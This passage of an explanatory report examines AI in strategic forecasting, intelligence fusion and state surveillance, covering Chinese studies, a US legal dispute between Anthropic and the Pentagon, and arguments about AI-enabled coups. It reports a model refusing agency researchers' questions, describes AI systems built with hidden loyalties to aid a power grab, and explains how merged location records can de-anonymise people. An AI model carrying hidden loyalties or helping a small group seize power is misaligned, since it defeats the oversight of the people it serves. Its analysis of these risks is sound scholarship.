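Calibration measures whether events that a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster who gives the average chance of rain every day can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing rainy days from dry ones. Grok was the best calibrated of the four single agents but the least accurate, because it was poor at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

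### Mistaking a threat for a plan

Expert forecasters reviewed 130 of the Opus agent's worst forecasts and found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. In the most important errors, the agent misread the intentions of political and business leaders, misjudging what they stood to gain or whether they would do what they had said.

In October 2025 a union of Nigerian university staff began a two-week warning strike. The agent gave a 72% chance that the union would start a new national strike of at least seven days by the end of the year, relying heavily on the union president's statement that the next phase would be "total" with "no going back". But he had also said that the union would meet again before deciding, and negotiators had reported progress on five of its seven demands. FutureSearch's system put the chance of a new strike at 30%. The union suspended its warning strike after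 nine days and reached an agreement in December.

The agent made the opposite mistake in Brazil. It gave a bill on recycling and reuse a 30% chance of passing the lower house by the end of the year, because the chamber had repeatedly scheduled votes and then not held them. It ran 17 searches on bill numbers and procedure, but none on climate. Brazil was about to host the UN climate summit and wanted an achievement to present there, and the chamber passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened. In a second run, the agent found out about the summit but raised its forecast only to 35%.

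It was impossible to tell from the words alone whether the Nigerian union's threat was a plan or a bargaining move, and the same was true of Russia's warning to Germany in 1914. Better models can learn to look for incentives, as FutureSearch's system did, but that will help less when a government's incentives are secret.

### Three harmless records and a merger

Combining sources can reveal a plan that none of them reveals alone. Suppose an investor watches 10,000 pairs of competing companies, and 100 pairs are secretly planning to merge. A broker sells her three kinds of records. Travel records show whether one company's finance director keeps flying to the other's home city. Purchasing records show whether one company has started buying software compatible with the other's accounts. Job advertisements show whether either company has stopped hiring for posts the other's staff could fill.

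| Record | Appears if a merger is planned | Appears otherwise | Chance of a merger, given this record alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Software | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Hiring | 50% | 5% | 9% |

Each record on its own has an innocent explanation and leaves a merger unlikely. If the records are independent apart from their link to mergers, all three appear for 10 of the 100 merging pairs and about 5 of the other 9,900. A pair with all three has a 67% chance of merging, which is high enough to make buying shares worthwhile.

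The investor would overestimate the chance of a merger by forgetting that other plans can leave the same records. Suppose another 200 pairs are planning joint sales ventures, which produce all three records as often as mergers do. They add 20 false matches, and the chance that a matching pair is planning a merger falls to 29%. As with decoy launchers, several clues are much less informative than they appear when they share a common cause. The companies could also create false clues deliberately by sending the finance director to several cities.

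Language models can make this kind of work cheaper because they read job advertisements and invoices without special training for each format. Their general training also covers why two merging companies might want compatible accounts. But an investor who has seen only a few mergers would be guessing at the percentages in the table.

Records are much better at revealing plans in progress than the limits that matter in bargaining. People preparing for a merger leave records because they need things like flights and software, but a board needs none of these to decide the lowest price it would accept.

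### Automated intelligence analysts

Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, expect governments to do this kind of fusion on a huge scale. They imagine a country of "CIA analysts in a data-center", a single system that combines satellite images, phone locations, social media records and documents and answers officials' questions about them. They argue that economic and military competition between states will increasingly depend on how capable a country's best AI models are and how much they cost to run.

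The paper includes a preliminary uplift study, which tests how much AI improves performance on a task. It also classifies the "ground truth" questions that such systems will answer and offers a general model of what determines their capabilities. Someone could check the answer to "Where is this brigade?", but the question of whether a president will order the brigade to attack may have no answer yet. Success on factual questions would therefore be weak evidence that the system could read intentions.

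FutureSearch's single agents took five or six minutes per question, read 5 to 20 pages in full and cost between $0.15 and $0.50. At those prices, a government could ask 1,000 questions a day for about $55,000 to $183,000 a year. It would also have to pay for any secret or commercial data, and for people to check the answers.

A randomised experiment offers some evidence that AI helps analysts. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, assigned 30 participants to analyse military material with or without an AI tool that searched and summarised text and picked out names. Under time pressure, the group with the tool produced clearly better assessments, although its members were no more confident in them. The tool helped less with ambiguous and contradictory information, which is common in evidence about intentions. The sample was small, and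 one of the researchers worked for Aleph Alpha, which helped develop the tool.

The newest systems are agents, which choose their own searches and tools, look at the results and decide what to do next. They are well suited to open-source intelligence, which is analysis of material that anyone can lawfully obtain or buy. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies and found far more demonstrations than careful tests. Hallucination, in which a model makes things up, was a concern in more than 20 of the studies, but only one had measured it in a working open-source intelligence system, finding a rate of 4% under favourable conditions. If each claim in a report had an independent 4% chance of being invented, a report with 25 claims would have a 64% chance of containing at least one invention.

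Palmieri and colleagues also show how much the choice of test matters. GPT-4o scored 91% on a multiple-choice cybersecurity test, while human experts averaged 72%. When other researchers had models sort through raw reports, investigate attackers and write up the results, no model did the harder parts well enough for working analysts.

The CIA is adopting these tools anyway. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had recently produced its first fully autonomous intelligence report, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. He also said that AI "coworkers" would draft judgements and flag trends but would not do the analysts' thinking for them, Government Executive (2026) reported. Analysts may find it hard to keep those tasks separate. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts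 may give AI assessments too much weight because the assessments sound authoritative.

### Deceiving the model

A target that knows a rival uses AI can try to mislead the system by planting documents, posting false job advertisements or staging phone calls. Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had tested agents only in conditions where nobody was trying to fool them. The published accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how these systems would perform against a hostile intelligence service.

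Mulligan thinks that AI-made deception will make human spies more valuable. If a government uses AI to create ten convincing fake calls for every important real one, an eavesdropper who records them all cannot tell that only one in eleven is genuine. A source inside the government may know which calls took place even if he never heard them, so he and the eavesdropper can together work out what was said in the real ones.

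Mulligan's other main argument is that a technical advantage shrinks as competitors adopt the same methods. When statistical methods reached horse racing in the 1980s, the gamblers who used them made enormous profits. Now every serious gambler has similar data and models, and the remaining edge comes partly from judgements that the models miss. Mulligan expects AI to make satellite analysis and other technical collection just as widely available. Human sources would then provide more of the advantage, particularly on leaders' intentions and on information in computers with no network connection.

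Mulligan is convincing about the value of a good source, but AI also makes good sources harder to get. He acknowledges that cameras and pattern-recognition software could expose officers meeting their agents, and that fabricators can use language models to invent secrets to sell. A spy's report could therefore become more valuable while spies become much rarer. His argument also assumes that technical collection will spread widely, which may not happen if a few governments keep the best models or data to themselves.

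### Average behaviour and one leader's decision

A forecaster can score well overall and still fail to predict the events that matter most. Suppose there are 1,000 possible invasions in a year and 10 of them happen. A forecaster who gives each one a 1% chance has an average Brier score of 0.0099, even though she cannot tell which countries are in danger. Perfect foresight would lower her score to 0, an improvement smaller than the gap between the Opus and Gemini agents in the table. Wars between major powers are rarer still, so a model has few past cases to learn from.

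Even with plenty of cases, predicting what a group will do is much easier than predicting one decision. Suppose 70% of governments back down in a certain kind of crisis. A forecaster who knows this could predict that about 700 of 1,000 such governments will back down, and would usually be right to within 30. For any one government, she could say only that it has a 70% chance of backing down.

The difference matters in bargaining. In the earlier example, A expects 67.5 if it knows only that B has a 50% chance of having a high cost of war, and 75 if it knows B's actual cost. A model trained on past disputes could give A a better estimate of that chance, but to expect the full 75, A needs to know this particular B's cost. An intercepted instruction, a well-placed spy or an unusually complete set of records might reveal it.

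A leader's past behaviour can mislead too, because people act differently under pressure. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had language models play leaders in simulated nuclear crises and found that they could predict their opponents' actions and reason about their thinking. But a model's strategy could change dramatically when a game had a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, played patiently and shrewdly in open-ended games but was vulnerable to nuclear gambles under a deadline. An opponent who had studied only its open-ended games would have missed this weakness. The players were all AI models, so the experiment doesn't show how well AI would predict a human leader.

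A negotiator also needs to know how a rival would respond to offers not yet made. This requires conditional forecasts, such as the chance that B will fight if A demands 85. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there think the systems have improved since but are still worse than the best human forecasters. Conditional forecasts will be difficult to check, because once A has made one demand, nobody can observe how B would have answered another.

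## What rulers can know about citizens and officials

A ruler also needs to know what people at home intend, especially those who might join a protest or a coup. But he can punish anyone who admits to opposing him, so his opponents have a strong reason to pretend they support him. The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for hiding one's real political views in public out of fear or prudence. Another economist, Ronald Wintrobe, described the resulting "dictator's dilemma," in which the more people fear a ruler, the less he can tell who really supports him.

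Suppose 900 of a town's 1,000 residents support the ruler and 100 oppose him. While the penalties for opposition are mild, half of the opponents admit it when an official asks, so the official reports 95% support and names 50 opponents. If the ruler then makes opposition a crime, and only one opponent in twenty still admits to it, the official's next report shows 99.5% support and names five. Real support is 90% throughout, so the ruler learns less from the second report even though it shows more support.

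Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, distinguishes a ruler's ignorance of citizens' views from citizens' ignorance of each other's views. Citizens who don't know what others think cannot tell whether anyone would join them in a protest. Free speech would inform both the ruler and the citizens. Surveillance appeals to a ruler because it can inform him without informing the citizens.

### How one arrest can stop a protest

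In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much a crowd can depend on one person. Suppose each of ten people has a threshold, the number of others who must join a protest before that person will, and the thresholds run from 0 to 9. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, the person with threshold 1 joins him, then the person with threshold 2 joins them, and so on until all ten are protesting.

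If the person with threshold 1 is in prison, the first protester still goes out, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others, so he remains alone. A ruler who knew the thresholds could therefore arrest one person instead of locking up all ten or sending in troops. Without that knowledge, he could not tell whether he faced a protest of ten or of one, because the town would look equally quiet the day before. Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including people who took part.

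This example makes the ruler's task unusually easy, because each person is the only one who can bring in the next. Even a random arrest would cut the protest to 4.5 people on average. Suppose instead that the ten people include two with each threshold from 0 to 4. If the ruler arrests any one of them, the other nine still protest. To prevent the protest, he would have to arrest both people with threshold 0. Large populations usually contain many such substitutes, so the ruler needs more arrests and more information.

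An arrest can also backfire. Suppose arresting the person with threshold 1 angers the others so much that each needs one fewer companion to join. The remaining thresholds become 0 to 8, and all nine people protest. Xu argues that governments have good reason to make repression less visible, partly to avoid a backlash and partly because frightened people hide their views even more carefully.

Surveillance can also prevent a protest without revealing anyone's threshold. If new cameras make each of the original ten people wait for one more person to protest before joining, nobody will go first. The ruler avoids a protest but still doesn't know who would join one if the cameras failed.

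### Officers planning a coup

An officer may also be willing to join a coup only if enough others do, and he has to hide this because the penalty is often death. Plotters therefore have to approach their colleagues one at a time. Suppose a plot needs five more officers, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that it stays secret is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the ruler also monitors phones and meetings and independently detects 30% of approaches, the chance falls to (0.9 × 0.7)⁵, or about 10%, which would deter many plotters from starting.

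Accurate knowledge is especially useful against a coup because few officers command troops near the capital, and plotters cannot easily replace one who is removed. A ruler who knows which commander the others are waiting for can transfer that commander to a distant province without arresting anybody.

But the ruler must rely on a security service to watch the officers, and its chief learns of a plot first. In October 1979, the director of South Korea's intelligence agency shot and killed President Park Chung-hee at dinner. Xu suggests that digital surveillance could reduce such risks because it needs fewer agents. A ruler who stops protests early also depends less on the army, which may make a military takeover less likely. Xu leaves testing this idea to future research. But a smaller security service would also have fewer people who could report a disloyal chief to the ruler.

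### The lasting cost of Stasi informers

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, recruited ordinary people to inform on colleagues, neighbours and friends. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) studied how this affected people after German reunification in 1990. They compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of administrative borders, and used features of the Stasi's organisation to isolate differences in spying that had little to do with local conditions. Simply comparing places with many and few informers could have been misleading, because the Stasi might have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state.

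Heavier spying left people with less trust in each other and in institutions long after the Stasi had gone. The study's 2016 version also found lower self-employment, higher unemployment and more people moving away during the 1990s and 2000s. These results measure the damage informers did but not how much the Stasi learned from them.

The Stasi's files did not save the East German government. The Stasi knew a great deal about the country's small opposition groups, but in the autumn of 1989 huge crowds of people who had never belonged to one joined the protests. By then there were too many protesters for selective arrests to work, and the Soviet Union would not send troops.

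### Digital surveillance and arrests in China

A ruler can also keep people quiet by improving their lives. Suppose he can prevent unrest in a town of 1,000 people either by spending £10 a head on welfare or by imprisoning his ten most determined opponents there at £200 each. If the police know who they are, prison costs £2,000 and welfare £10,000. But if only one arrest in ten is correct, catching all ten takes 100 arrests and costs £20,000. Prison is cheaper when more than one arrest in five is correct. Xu's theory therefore predicts that better surveillance will lead to more political arrests and less generous public services.

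He tested this on about 3,000 Chinese counties. In 1998 China's Ministry of Public Security proposed a surveillance system called the Golden Shield Project. It connected police databases to identity scanners in places such as hotels, internet cafés and railway stations, and to software that searched websites for signs of unrest. If someone on a police blacklist bought a ticket to Beijing to present a petition, the system alerted police in the person's home area, who could stop the journey.

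About 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, had finished the first phase by 2005, and about 280 had not. Xu compared how much spending changed in counties in the two groups, so that lasting differences between them would cancel out. Security spending rose 11.6% more in counties that had the system. Using a second method, which adjusts for each county's earlier spending, Xu estimates the difference at 3.6%. Xu treats these figures as upper and lower bounds.

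Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in counties with the system. The shortfall in spending on public services was about 60% larger than the increase in security spending, so higher security spending alone doesn't explain the shortfall.

Xu also studied a later phase, which brought networks of street cameras to about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. On average, a pilot county made roughly 0.1 more political arrests a year than it otherwise would have. Xu describes this as almost a doubling, because the average county made 0.13 a year. In a typical county of 500,000 people, that is about one extra arrest every ten years. The records, which human rights groups helped to compile, certainly miss some cases. By 2017 the gap between pilot counties and others had closed. The police may already have arrested most of the active dissidents, or dissidents may have learned to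 avoid detection.

The evidence on arrests is stronger than the evidence on spending. Xu identified the 40 early prefectures from ministry awards for finishing the work well, so their police may have been unusually keen. His spending data also end in 2007, only two years after the first phase, and include spending on ordinary crime-fighting. Neither part of the study measures whether surveillance prevented protests.

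### Does facial recognition reduce unrest?

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied the effect on protests directly, combining news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, the police bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the following quarter.

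Because police forces buy AI after unrest, places with a lot of AI may have more unrest even if the technology helps suppress it. Some weather makes protests more likely, particularly when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. To avoid the first problem, Beraja and colleagues checked whether such weather had less effect on protests where the police had already bought more AI.

An extra standard deviation of police AI cut the effect of favourable weather on protests by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone didn't reduce it, which suggests that police had lacked ways to search their footage. AI bought by organisations such as public banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local governments that like new technology. After buying AI, police forces also hired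 fewer people, and a larger share of new hires worked at desks.

The purchases also helped the AI industry. Two years after a firm won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products than otherwise expected, an increase of 49%. Some were for commercial customers. A state that buys AI to control its citizens can therefore also fund the development of new surveillance tools.

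The estimated effect on unrest is less certain than the effect on purchases because, although weather is close to random, the amount of AI a police force owns is not. In the simplest version of the analysis, the result is also only just distinguishable from zero. Beraja and colleagues say their findings don't mean that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Facial recognition identifies the people at a protest but doesn't reveal what anyone thinks. It may have worked by frightening people away, in which case the police learned little about the views of those who stayed at home.

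### How people respond to being watched

Digital surveillance may damage trust less than the Stasi's informers did, because nobody has to suspect a friend. Later research by Xu, summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), compared the two kinds of surveillance in an experiment and found that both discouraged people from taking part in politics. A national survey and a comparison based on the 2015 chemical explosion in Tianjin supported this finding for digital surveillance. Xu concluded that digital surveillance can spread quickly without much resistance because people find it less intrusive.

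Chen and Zhan (2025) suggest in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance* that this acceptance has limits. In two experiments, they asked more than 2,000 Chinese internet users about four increasingly intrusive kinds of digital control, starting with cameras in public places. Some participants first read that the state used surveillance to control people. Chen and Zhan argue that people weigh each measure's risks against its benefits, so they may accept street cameras but reject something more intrusive.

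The effect of surveillance may also wear off. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance* that people who know they are being watched follow everyday rules more closely at first, but become less careful as they get used to it and learn what they can get away with. A government that relied on fear of cameras would then have to keep punishing people to maintain that fear.

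Surveys about surveillance in China may understate opposition, because people who hide their views from the police may also hide them from researchers.

### When the data mislead the ruler

In a 2022 Foreign Affairs essay, Farrell, Newman and the political scientist Jeremy Wallace argued that AI could make an autocrat's information problem worse. A model trained on what frightened people write and cautious officials report will reproduce their pretence. An autocrat lacks the elections, courts and free press that can correct a democratic leader's mistakes, and may trust the model because it looks objective.

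Officials misled rulers in this way long before AI. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported grain harvests far larger than the real ones. The state used those reports to decide how much grain to take from the countryside, and tens of millions of people starved. A model trained on the same reports would also have overestimated the food supply.

Suppose 30% of the people in one province are unhappy with the government, and one in five of them complains online. In a second province, half the people are unhappy, but the police are harsher and only one unhappy person in 25 complains. Complaints come from 6% of people in the first province and 2% in the second, so a model that counts complaints will wrongly rate the second province as calmer. Collecting a hundred times as many posts would increase the model's confidence in this ranking without correcting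 it.

This is a good argument about whether a ruler can learn what people think, but it applies much less to tracking opponents he already knows about. The police can stop a petitioner at a railway station whether or not he has been honest about his opinions. The Chinese studies suggest that surveillance can help a government make arrests and reduce protests even without learning how people feel. AI could therefore help a ruler stay in power while he remains badly wrong about the economy, his popularity or his chances in a war.

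A ruler could correct some of these errors with evidence that is hard to fake, such as satellite images to check reported harvests and electricity use to check reported factory output. Censors can keep copies of the posts they delete, so the government can see more than the public does, though not the posts that people were afraid to write. People may be more honest in private messages until they learn that the police read them.

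Surveys can also protect the people who answer them. Suppose a survey asks people whether they are unhappy with the government. Each person secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 65% say "yes", about 50 percentage points come from heads. The other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30% of people are unhappy. No single "yes" proves that the person who gave it is unhappy. The ruler learns how many people are unhappy without learning who they are, which would help him fix grievances but not choose whom to arrest. For the method to work, people have to believe that nobody is watching the coin.

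The hardest change would be to stop punishing people for bad news. Xu cites research suggesting that some dictators allow some press freedom or hold elections to learn about grievances and monitor local officials. This works only while critics expect to be safe. If the ruler uses this information to make arrests, he recreates the fear that made his data unreliable, unless he can hide how he used it.

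### How the United States buys and merges personal records

A democratic government can learn what people think from elections, polls and open criticism. But its agencies can still use personal data to find and follow individuals, and in the United States they can buy much of it from data brokers, companies that sell records such as the locations of people's phones. A panel advising the director of national intelligence reported in 2022 that the data on sale covered nearly everyone and included sensitive details that agencies could once get only by targeting a particular person, if at all.

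Agencies also hold records that they collected for separate purposes, such as taxation and health care. In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with each other. The following month the tax agency agreed to help immigration officials find people they wanted to deport. The administration said the order would reduce waste and fraud, and matching records can catch someone who claims the same benefit twice. Critics object that the government may use information against people who gave it for a different purpose.

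Merging records makes it easy to identify people in supposedly anonymous data. Suppose a broker sells location data for phones in a city of a million people, without the owners' names. One phone is usually on a block with 100 residents at night and in a building with 500 workers during the day. If where people live is unrelated to where they work, the expected number of people who match both places by chance is only 0.05. An agency with address and employment records could therefore probably name the owner, then see which meetings or protests the phone was at.

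*We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) argues that AI removes the main practical limit on mass surveillance, the shortage of people to analyse the data. When Congress asked the NSA about its mass collection programme after the Snowden leaks of 2013, the only result the agency could point to was a single $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Ball thinks language models could now search such data and identify protest organisers in real time.

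His most alarming scenario, in which federal agents use AI personas to infiltrate protest groups, is hypothetical. His claim that the technology is ready is based on interviews, and he doesn't describe a test of a complete system. The research on linking anonymous accounts supports part of that claim, but police who relied on such links would sometimes pursue the wrong person. Democratic courts might object to such mistakes, but a government that wanted to intimidate protesters might not mind them.

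In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems used in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. The six included a US network of cameras that read number plates, British vans with live facial recognition and a Chinese police platform. The researchers found many of the same features that make abuse easier in both democracies and autocracies, including administrative data turned over to law enforcement, gaps in regulation and staff who ignored the rules for human review. They had expected these features to differ greatly between the two kinds of government.

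Sania and colleagues also warn that splitting a system among many organisations doesn't necessarily make it safer, because each can blame the others when something goes wrong. They chose the six systems partly because enough public information about them was available, so the study cannot show how common these problems are. Similar technical features can have very different consequences where courts and voters can stop their use.

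### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 a dispute over the use of AI for surveillance reached the US courts. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the Defense Department. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the company's restrictions because he feared the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company in February of endangering national security. The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred its products from defence contracts.

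The department argues that it cannot depend on a supplier that might block operations it considers authorised and necessary. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, cites evidence of two earlier problems. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and the company had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations.

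Anthropic argues that the government is punishing it for refusing the department's demands and criticising its views on AI. Agencies can already legally buy and combine a great deal of data, so Anthropic's concern about surveillance applies even if the government obeys the law. That concern is compatible with the department's concern about reliability, and the courts have to some extent accepted both.

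The department had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each in a different court. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation under one law was retaliation for the company's public criticism and did not reflect a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that this law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

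The second ruling left the ban in force for defence work but not for the rest of the federal government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) points out that the government might now use the same law against other US companies whose restrictions conflict with its plans. Neither ruling settled whether the government may use AI to analyse Americans' personal records on a large scale. Anthropic's refusal limits such surveillance only if the government cannot get a comparable model elsewhere.

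In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to deny the request, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had overturned smaller panels' rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

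## The argument that a few AI-enabled holders would dominate

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that powerful AI could let one government control its own people and perhaps the whole world. He described this AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning a huge number of systems that each think as well as a human genius and all work for the same owner.

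Amodei lists four tools such an owner could use: swarms of autonomous drones, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. Only surveillance and advice are about knowing more than others. He imagines AI that can break into almost any computer, read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. He calls the adviser a "virtual Bismarck", after the Prussian statesman who united Germany in 1871 through diplomacy and three short wars. It would advise on diplomacy, military strategy, research and the economy, and work out how best to use the other three tools.

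The AI would need extraordinary accuracy to produce a reliable list of dissenters. Suppose 1% of a country's 100 million adults are committed opponents, and the AI classifies 95% of opponents and 95% of everyone else correctly. Its list would contain 950,000 opponents and 4.95 million other people, so about one name in six would be right. At 99.9% accuracy, nine names in ten would be right, but the AI could hardly be that accurate about people who hide their views. A ruler could still use the less accurate list to decide whom to watch more closely.

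### Coups by people with exclusive access

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three dangers that might let one person or a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only those leaders. Developers could build systems with hidden loyalties. And a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

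Forethought expects fewer organisations, and fewer people within them, to have access to the best AI. A single training run may cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, so fewer organisations will be able to pay for the largest models. A government might also merge the leading projects into one. Inside each organisation, many researchers currently need the newest models for their work, but AI could replace those researchers. Executives could then demand unrestricted, unmonitored use of the models and direct more computing power to their own projects. When Forethought wrote this in April 2025, developers did not have to tell the public what their internal models could do.

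Forethought acknowledges that all three dangers depend on AI much more advanced than the systems of 2025. Its *Design sketches* (2026) proposes AI tools for forecasting and for analysing public information, and raises a milder worry. If forecasts keep improving as buyers spend more on computing power, the richest buyers could use the best forecasts to outmanoeuvre or manipulate everyone else, and so become richer still. Forethought's best guess is that the tools would do more good than harm, particularly if many people could use them.

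### Six premises

Neither Amodei nor Forethought sets out the whole argument from knowledge to dominance step by step. It seems to need six premises:

1. A holder that knows what others can do and what they intend can gain at their expense.
2. AI removes the shortage of analysts, so the gains grow with data and computing power.
3. Only a few actors have the data and the best models.
4. The holder can reinvest its gains, so its lead grows.
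5. Targets cannot hide, deceive the holder or catch up.
6. The holder can act on what it knows.

An argument like this can fail even if every premise is likely. If each of the six premises had an independent 80% chance of being true, all six would be true only 26% of the time. But the premises are probably correlated, because a breakthrough in AI would make several of them more likely. Suppose a breakthrough has a 50% chance of happening, and each premise is 95% likely with it and 65% likely without it. Each premise is still 80% likely overall, but the chance that all six are true rises to 41%. These figures are invented, but they help explain why people who expect such a breakthrough find the argument much more convincing than people who don't.

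### Gains at other people's expense

The first premise is true, but the gains may be small. In the earlier bargaining example, knowing a rival's limit was worth at most 8.6 on a prize of 100.

A holder could use its advantage against many rivals at once. When there was a 30% chance that B's cost of war was high, knowing the true cost gained A an average of 6 at B's expense. In fifty such disputes, each with a different rival, A would gain about 300, three times the value of any one prize. Each rival would lose only 6, so none would have much reason to take on the burden of an alliance against A. A could keep this leverage for a long time, but it would have strategic dominance only if the fifty could no longer stop it even by joining forces.

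Amodei compares a country facing a rival's "country of geniuses" to mice fighting humans. Most of the humans' advantage in this comparison comes from better weapons and planning, which an actor could have without any special knowledge of its opponent.

### What extra computing power buys

AI can already do much of an analyst's work for a few cents or dollars per question, so the first half of the second premise is probably true. But that doesn't mean the holder's gains will keep growing. Forethought points out that careful analysis of public information is expensive today, which gives large organisations and intelligence agencies an advantage. Cheaper analysis would reduce that advantage.

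The concern about dominance would return if more spending kept buying better answers. But the gains could be modest. If each doubling of spending on a forecast removed 2% of the remaining error, someone who spent a thousand times as much as a rival, which is about ten doublings, would have a forecast with about 18% less error. That would be valuable in a financial market, but the spender would still be far from knowing what a rival will do.

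Computing power is much better at extending a search. A holder with a thousand times as much can read a thousand times as many people's messages, or follow a thousand times as many companies. Amodei gives the example of a government recording every conversation in public places, which he thinks the US constitution would probably allow. Until recently nobody could have listened to so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them and combine them into a picture of most citizens' loyalties. The second premise is therefore more convincing for a state watching its population than for a state trying to predict one foreign leader.

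Easier analysis could also make private data more valuable. If everyone can draw the same conclusions from public records, only those who hold private records still have an advantage. Forethought expects people to become more selective about what they reveal once anyone can analyse it, which would increase that advantage. It still thinks better use of public information would probably outweigh this, but says it isn't confident.

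### Restricted models in 2026

Several of the most capable models of 2026 went first to small groups. In *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, O'Brien (2026) reported that Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline in June to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. On the same day, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol.

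In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, to a small number of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of these, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI reported 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers and proposed fixes. A government that had found the same flaws could have kept them secret and used them to read other people's data.

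Amodei has written that an earlier model of this kind, Claude Mythos Preview, proves "beyond doubt" that AI models are tools of national strategic consequence. The number of flaws supports his claim, but a flaw gives an attacker an advantage only until someone repairs it.

Most of these restrictions only delayed wider access. OpenAI expected to release GPT-5.6 Sol more broadly within weeks. On the day it gave GPT-6 Cyber to a select group, it opened the previous version, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to every customer in its programme for authorised security work. Other restrictions limit what a model will do. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup for programmers, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is on general sale, but has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Only organisations that pass Anthropic's checks, and some business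 customers using its security product, can use Mythos 5.2.

### A secret about encryption

A more serious case became public on 2 December, when US cybersecurity officials said that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to new encryption.

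OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying encryption while testing unreleased models. They told the government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. A few other technology companies received briefings. Cloudflare's chief executive confirmed that he had attended one and could not yet share all the details, according to The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’: Tech giants urge encryption overhaul after AI warning*.

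For a time, two companies and one government therefore knew something important about the security of other people's messages. This is the best real example so far of the exclusive access that Forethought fears, although nobody outside has shown that the knowledge let them read anything they couldn't read before. The companies used it to warn others. They plan to finish moving their own systems to safer encryption in the first half of 2027, and organisations that take longer could still be vulnerable if someone makes the attack practical.

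The case also suggests that such a secret is hard to keep. Two laboratories independently found weaknesses within months, and OpenAI warned that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

### Four months behind

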